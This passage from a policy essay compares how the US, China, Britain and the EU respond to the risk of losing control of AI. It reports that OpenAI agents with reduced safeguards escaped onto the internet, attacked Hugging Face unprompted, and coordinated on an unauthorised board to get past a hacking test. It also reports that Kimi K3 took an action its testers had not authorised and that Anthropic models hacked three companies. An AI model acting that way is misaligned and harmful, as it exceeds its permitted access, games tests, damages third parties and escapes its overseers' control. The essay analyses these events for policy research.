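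Forkast describes a dispute over whether the test environment's default settings were too loose, which affects how much the Kimi K3 result reveals about the model. The institute replied that evaluators are supposed to adjust the settings to the risks they face. If the limits were weak, the result is weaker evidence that the model can escape restrictions, though the model still did something its testers had not authorised.

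The institute had also tested Kimi K3 for misuse, together with its American counterpart, CAISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) finds the model well behind the best American models at hacking but ahead of earlier open-weight ones, with safeguards that did not stop it from attempting attacks. The joint work with Washington examined what an attacker could do with a Chinese model, while the work on models acting without permission covered both American and Chinese developers.

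The institute does all of this as research. It is not a regulator, and it tests models by agreement with their developers. The Labour Party won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but the government had introduced no such law when it renamed the institute. Three days before the renaming, Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. Britain has no national lead to lose, but it wants American investment and security cooperation, so it may have more at stake in the race than its own developers alone would suggest.

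### What the European code requires

Of the three, only the EU has binding duties that explicitly cover loss of control. Its AI Act of 2024 applies special rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to carry this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the main threshold in President Biden's order. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, test the models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

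The act leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's chapter on safety and security must examine four risks for every such model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour
- loss of control

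The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It mentions deception, self-replication and power-seeking as possible sources. Since the loss need not be permanent, a developer cannot dismiss the risk just because it thinks human extinction is far-fetched.

The European Union applies the same procedure to misuse and loss of control. The developer first decides what level of risk it would accept and how it would recognise that level. It then tests the model, normally with outside evaluators as well as its own staff, and adds safeguards. If the risk is still unacceptable, it must take further measures, such as holding the model back. Before release, it sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes copying its own weights out of the developer's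 systems, the developer must make a first report within five days.

Developers must obey the act whether or not they sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and must show by other means that it complies with the act. The act allows the Commission to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and set August 2026 as the start date for this power.

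The duties have important gaps. Developers set their own thresholds for acceptable risk, within limits that the AI Office can question. The act also focuses on models that companies put on the European market, so it does much less to constrain a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratory. The July 2026 incident involved models under test, and a system that automates AI research might never go on sale.

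### How far the comparison supports the prediction

| | Stake in the race | Official work on loss of control | Binding duties on developers that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Highest | Recommended research | None in general federal law since 2025 |
| China | High | Three frameworks and a speech by Xi | None found in the main rules |
| Britain | Low, but close to the United States | Tests, research funding and incident reports | None |
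| European Union | Low | One of four risks in the code of practice | Assessment, testing and reporting |

The cases at either end of the table fit the third prediction, but those in the middle do not. Britain has less at stake than China but places no stricter requirements on its developers over loss of control. Despite China's high stake, its leader has raised loss of control in speeches, which is more than the United States has done.

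The European rules are also weak evidence that Europeans fear loss of control more than Americans do. The largest and most expensive models that the code covers are mostly American, so the costs of a duty to test for loss of control fall largely on foreigners, much like the costs of Washington's chip controls. The convenience explanation can therefore account for the European rules too.

A different legal tradition may explain the EU's rules just as well. The EU has long regulated products such as machinery and medical devices before anything goes wrong, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. That tradition explains why the EU has an AI law but not why the law covers loss of control, which probably has something to do with the choice of experts. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report and has warned about loss of control for years, helped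 chair the drafting of the code's safety chapter.

Comparing positions within the EU is more helpful, because the legal tradition is roughly constant. In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two of the few European companies trying to compete in such models. The European Parliament wanted binding rules, and the final act included them. So even within the EU, the resistance came largely from governments with national champions to protect. But they objected to the burden on these companies, and there is little sign that their objection depended on which danger the rules addressed.

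Britain and the United States are also useful to compare because they share a language, a broadly similar legal tradition and close intelligence ties. Both renamed their institutes in 2025 to put security first, and the two institutes test models together. But the British institute has kept loss of control as a large and public part of its work, while CAISI concentrates on misuse. Neither legal tradition nor domestic political control explains much of this difference. One plausible reason is Britain's smaller stake. Another is the British institute's early start and its staff, many of whom came from the AI safety field. The difference is in research and publication, and so far it has not extended to restraint.

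China fits the prediction less well. According to Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem when Chinese models lagged, and began to give it more attention as those models approached the frontier. If China talked about control mainly because it was behind, the talk should have faded as its models improved. The change Lu describes is consistent with a government coming to believe in a danger as its own companies began to create it. Lu also offers a less flattering reason, which is that a country seeking to lead the world on AI has to show other governments that it shares their concerns.

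The Communist Party wanted "controllable" technology long before 2024, so its desire for domestic political control also does not explain why its experts began to write about self-replicating systems. That desire could explain why the idea of losing control of AI met so little resistance, since an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control. American officials who fear regulation more than they fear AI have no comparable reason to welcome the idea.

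New Chinese rules would make the motives clearer. Schaefer expects stricter testing before release, and a requirement to test for loss of control would show that Beijing was willing to delay its own developers because of that risk. Limits on foreigners' access to Chinese open models would be harder to interpret because, as Arcesati points out, they might come from concern about unsafe AI or from a wish to stop know-how from leaking abroad.

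## What governments did after AI agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another American company, without being told to. The incident removed one possible reason for governments' delay in dealing with loss of control, which was that they had never seen a real case. The convenience explanation predicts that officials would talk more about the danger after such an incident but still avoid strict limits on their own countries' developers, unless a rival credibly offered to accept the same limits.

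### What the agents did

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It had been running several models with reduced safeguards to test how well they could hack. The models got online through weaknesses in OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to OpenAI, the main cause was a research model it kept for internal use.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then sent three researchers to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. METR (2026) focused on the week from 7 to 13 July. According to the Washington Examiner's summary of the findings, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, whereas earlier accounts had mentioned one or two. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, trying to work out how to get past a common hacking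 test.

The incident is good evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its agents for days, but much weaker evidence that it could lose control for good. OpenAI was slow to notice the attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites sources who told Reuters that the company found out only after somebody had notified the FBI. A sceptic could still reasonably play the incident down, because nobody was hurt, the economic damage was small, and a model taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards is more likely to hack something than one answering customers' questions.

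### A hack, a company's failure or loss of control

Officials could treat the incident as a cyberattack and respond with better defences, or treat it as a failure by OpenAI and perhaps punish the company. If they treated it as loss of control, they would have reason to limit how every frontier developer builds and tests its models.

The Trump administration does not seem to have publicly chosen a name for the incident. A White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to a news report republished by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. When The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had told the federal authorities, the FBI declined to comment and the White House's cyber office had not replied by publication. Trump said he was looking at controls on AI.

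Two members of Congress, the Democrat Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, were more direct. They proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario". They defined this as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. The definition covers the July incident and does not depend on whether humans could ever lose control permanently.

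Other people interpreted the incident in terms of what already worried them. Axios presented it mainly as a warning about hacking that could hit hospitals and public utilities. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, said the administration's regulation of AI was inadequate to the national security threat. By the time The Jerusalem Post covered the reaction, Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies. The newspaper reported that Democrats and conservative Trump supporters both blamed the president's ties to the technology industry for the limited response to the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's disclosure.

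Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out in Fortune (2026) that the public knew about the incident only because OpenAI and Hugging Face had chosen to disclose it. No existing policy on frontier AI would have required them to tell even the government. Toner called this an "enormous blind spot", because companies use their most advanced models internally before anyone outside has examined them.

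The blind spot makes sense if officials had been thinking about misuse. The administration had become much stricter in the months before July, as models got better at helping human hackers. Checking a model before its public release is enough to stop hackers from using it, but an unreleased model that acts on its own can do damage before that check. So the government had restrained its developers somewhat, but too late in the process to prevent the attack.

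### A slowdown joined to chip controls

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" and gave the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Milder incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere, and he thought every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

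Amodei also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers would not have learned much from studying them for longer. Models in 2026 can do both, he argued, which makes extra time more useful. He wanted companies to take as long as they needed to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to check that they had, but he did not want to halt training.

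But Amodei paired this slowdown with limits on chip sales to China. In November he summarised the plan by saying that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He believes authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. China could use a slowdown to catch up if there were no controls, but he thought that with controls in place developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

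This was a sensible way to present a slowdown to Americans who worry about losing the lead. The plan looked much worse in Beijing, because Chinese developers would have to slow down while also remaining short of chips. The *Global Times* and China's foreign ministry both read the essay as an attempt to hold China back.

Even a government that fears loss of control might refuse a joint slowdown. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, a joint slowdown was worth 2.7 to such a government if neither side gained on the other. Suppose China expected to gain 3 by catching up, and a slowdown with chip controls would prevent that. The deal would then be worth −0.3 to China, which would turn it down. A government that thought loss of control was nonsense would also turn it down, so Beijing's reaction is very weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

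Washington could make the deal more attractive by offering to relax the controls gradually as inspectors confirmed Chinese developers were keeping to the limits. But that would remove the protection for the American lead that Amodei considered essential. Chips may also be less of an incentive than they used to be. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own.

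China could not have accepted the essay as an offer, because Amodei runs a company that competes with Chinese developers and he has no power over export controls. Testing the fifth prediction, on reciprocal restraint, would require one government to make such an offer to another. Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have made one between July and early December.

President Trump answered the call for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins with AI wins", and he thought winning would help with the risks. This resembles Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for racing, except that Aschenbrenner wanted to use part of the lead to work on safety, which Trump did not suggest. Trump did not deny that there were risks, so disbelief is not the most natural reading of his answer. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails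 because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

A president is unlikely to state the convenience explanation much more openly than that. But the American lead is only Trump's stated motive. If his critics are right about his ties to the industry, he may also have had a less respectable one.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The presidents of the United States and China had agreed to a government dialogue on AI in May, before the incident, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said at the time that the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, which include terrorists and criminals. Quartz (2026) reports that China wanted technical rather than political discussions. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*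 (2026).

Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On 25 and 26 September, the two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
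| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |
| Limits on development | None | None |

("Super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI, so the American title does not mean that the talks were confined to machines far more capable than people.)

The channel was the most relevant result. Bessent wanted it to let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such warnings are useful for accidents but not much use against deliberate attacks, because a government that attacked its rival would be unlikely to report it. In May the Americans had talked about keeping models away from outsiders, and by the autumn they were also preparing for models that went wrong while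 their developers were running them. The July incident probably contributed to this change.

A channel also fits the convenience explanation, because it doesn't slow either country down. Its main weakness is that the US government can warn China only about incidents it knows of, and American companies had no general federal duty to report them. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

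Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to use their next meeting to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement "firmly in command". Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session that month. The public accounts describe what the presidents told each other but do not mention a working channel or a shared method of testing.

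The main result seems to have been an understanding between Trump and Xi about military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first describes it broadly, saying humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also gives a narrower version, that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement, which would leave many smaller decisions to machines.

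The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control, and that Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports a wider agreement on guardrails, but Xiong's account does not mention one, and "minimum guardrails" may just refer to the military understanding.

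If the broad version is accurate, the understanding goes further than the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. As with that statement, neither side can check whether the other is complying. The understanding would also do nothing about a commercial developer losing control of a model during a test. Bessent stressed that it had "nothing to do with competition", which may be why both sides could accept it.

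Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. He acknowledged that AI had harmful elements and needed careful management.

Bessent also said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. He said this four months after American models had attacked an American company. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) points out that a Chinese open-source model helped with the defence in that case. Bessent may well be right that criminals and spies use Chinese models, but his remarks show how easily an official can go back to blaming a foreign culprit, even soon after a serious incident without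 one.

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress had also started work on AI legislation before July. The chief sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but it came from a longer draft they had released earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. ArcaMax reports that the head of a safety group had already praised that draft for its attention to loss of control, though he objected to its overriding state laws.

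The July version of the bill mostly required developers to provide information. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk among the bill's requirements, with stricter duties for larger developers. The sponsors wanted national standards to replace differing state rules, and Obernolte promised that the bill would keep the United States "the global leader in AI".

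By December the proposals were much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Named backers | Powers that bear on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Evaluations and the power to block a model, but no binding federal safety standards |
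| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | The same, and developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | The same, with government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with what happened in July. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed the attack sooner, and the liability rule fits Hugging Face's position almost exactly. A release rule alone would have made no difference, because OpenAI was still testing the models. The same powers could also help against misuse, since a regulator could block models that would help terrorists as well as models that might escape.

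The limit on how fast capabilities grow is the only one of these powers meant to slow development itself. It would also be the biggest disadvantage in the race with China if China did not adopt something similar. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, which is long compared with Amodei's 6 to 12 months.

None of the three is law, and they seem to have little support. Republicans led the July bill, but only one Republican is among the named backers of the December proposals. Beyer was worried about human extinction from AI long before the incident, so his support is not a sign that the incident changed his mind. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Sponsors will have to reintroduce anything that has not passed before a new Congress begins in January 2027.

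Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act would in effect write into law what the Trump administration already does. The administration's reviews are now secret, but a statute would give the public a chance to see the rules and would be harder for a later president to drop.

### What had changed by December

Officials had changed their rhetoric, agreed to open a channel with China and written much stronger bills, but no government had placed a binding limit on how fast its developers could build more capable systems. This is roughly what the convenience explanation predicts after a serious incident. However, some of the changes would probably have happened anyway, and some limits may still come.

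The largest voluntary step was Anthropic's training delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November. He said no particular incident had prompted it, and Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, expected it to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. So even a company that talks about loss of control more than most was holding models back partly because people might misuse them.

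The White House's "SI Force" gave all frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A September accord between the White House and the companies had recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators that Amodei wanted. Auditors could catch some failures before they spread, but hiring one need not slow a company down. If the deadline rests only on the accord, it also depends on the companies' cooperation.

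Amodei had asked Washington to slow development and to keep restricting chip sales to China. By the end of November the government had tightened the rules on Chinese access to chips but had not slowed development. The scandal at Nvidia explains the timing better than the idea that officials simply took the half of the proposal that burdened China, and the fact that H200 sales to China remained legal also counts against that idea. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new rules as a test of the truce between the two countries, so the rules may also have made an agreement on restraint less likely.

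Five months is too short to judge Congress. The European Union needed three years to turn the Commission's proposal into the AI Act, and American elections took up much of the autumn. The president can act faster, without waiting for a law. Within a few months, the administration became stricter about models that help hackers, and it reportedly asked companies to pause research on breaking encryption. Legislative delay therefore cannot fully explain why it apparently did nothing similar about AI agents acting on their own. It may have addressed that risk in its reviews, which are secret, since a model that is good at hacking is dangerous both when people misuse it and when it acts on its own.

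AI was also improving faster that year, models had become much better at finding security flaws, and officials were hearing new warnings about encryption. Any of these could have led to stronger bills without the attack on Hugging Face, so comparing July with December cannot separate the attack's effect from theirs.

A requirement to report serious incidents would be a better test than a general slowdown. It would barely reduce the American lead and would close the gap that Toner described, and the channel with China can hardly work without it. In early December, federal law still had no such requirement. If Congress and the president leave it out for another year, concern about the lead will be a poor excuse, and disbelief in the risk or pressure from the companies will be more likely reasons.
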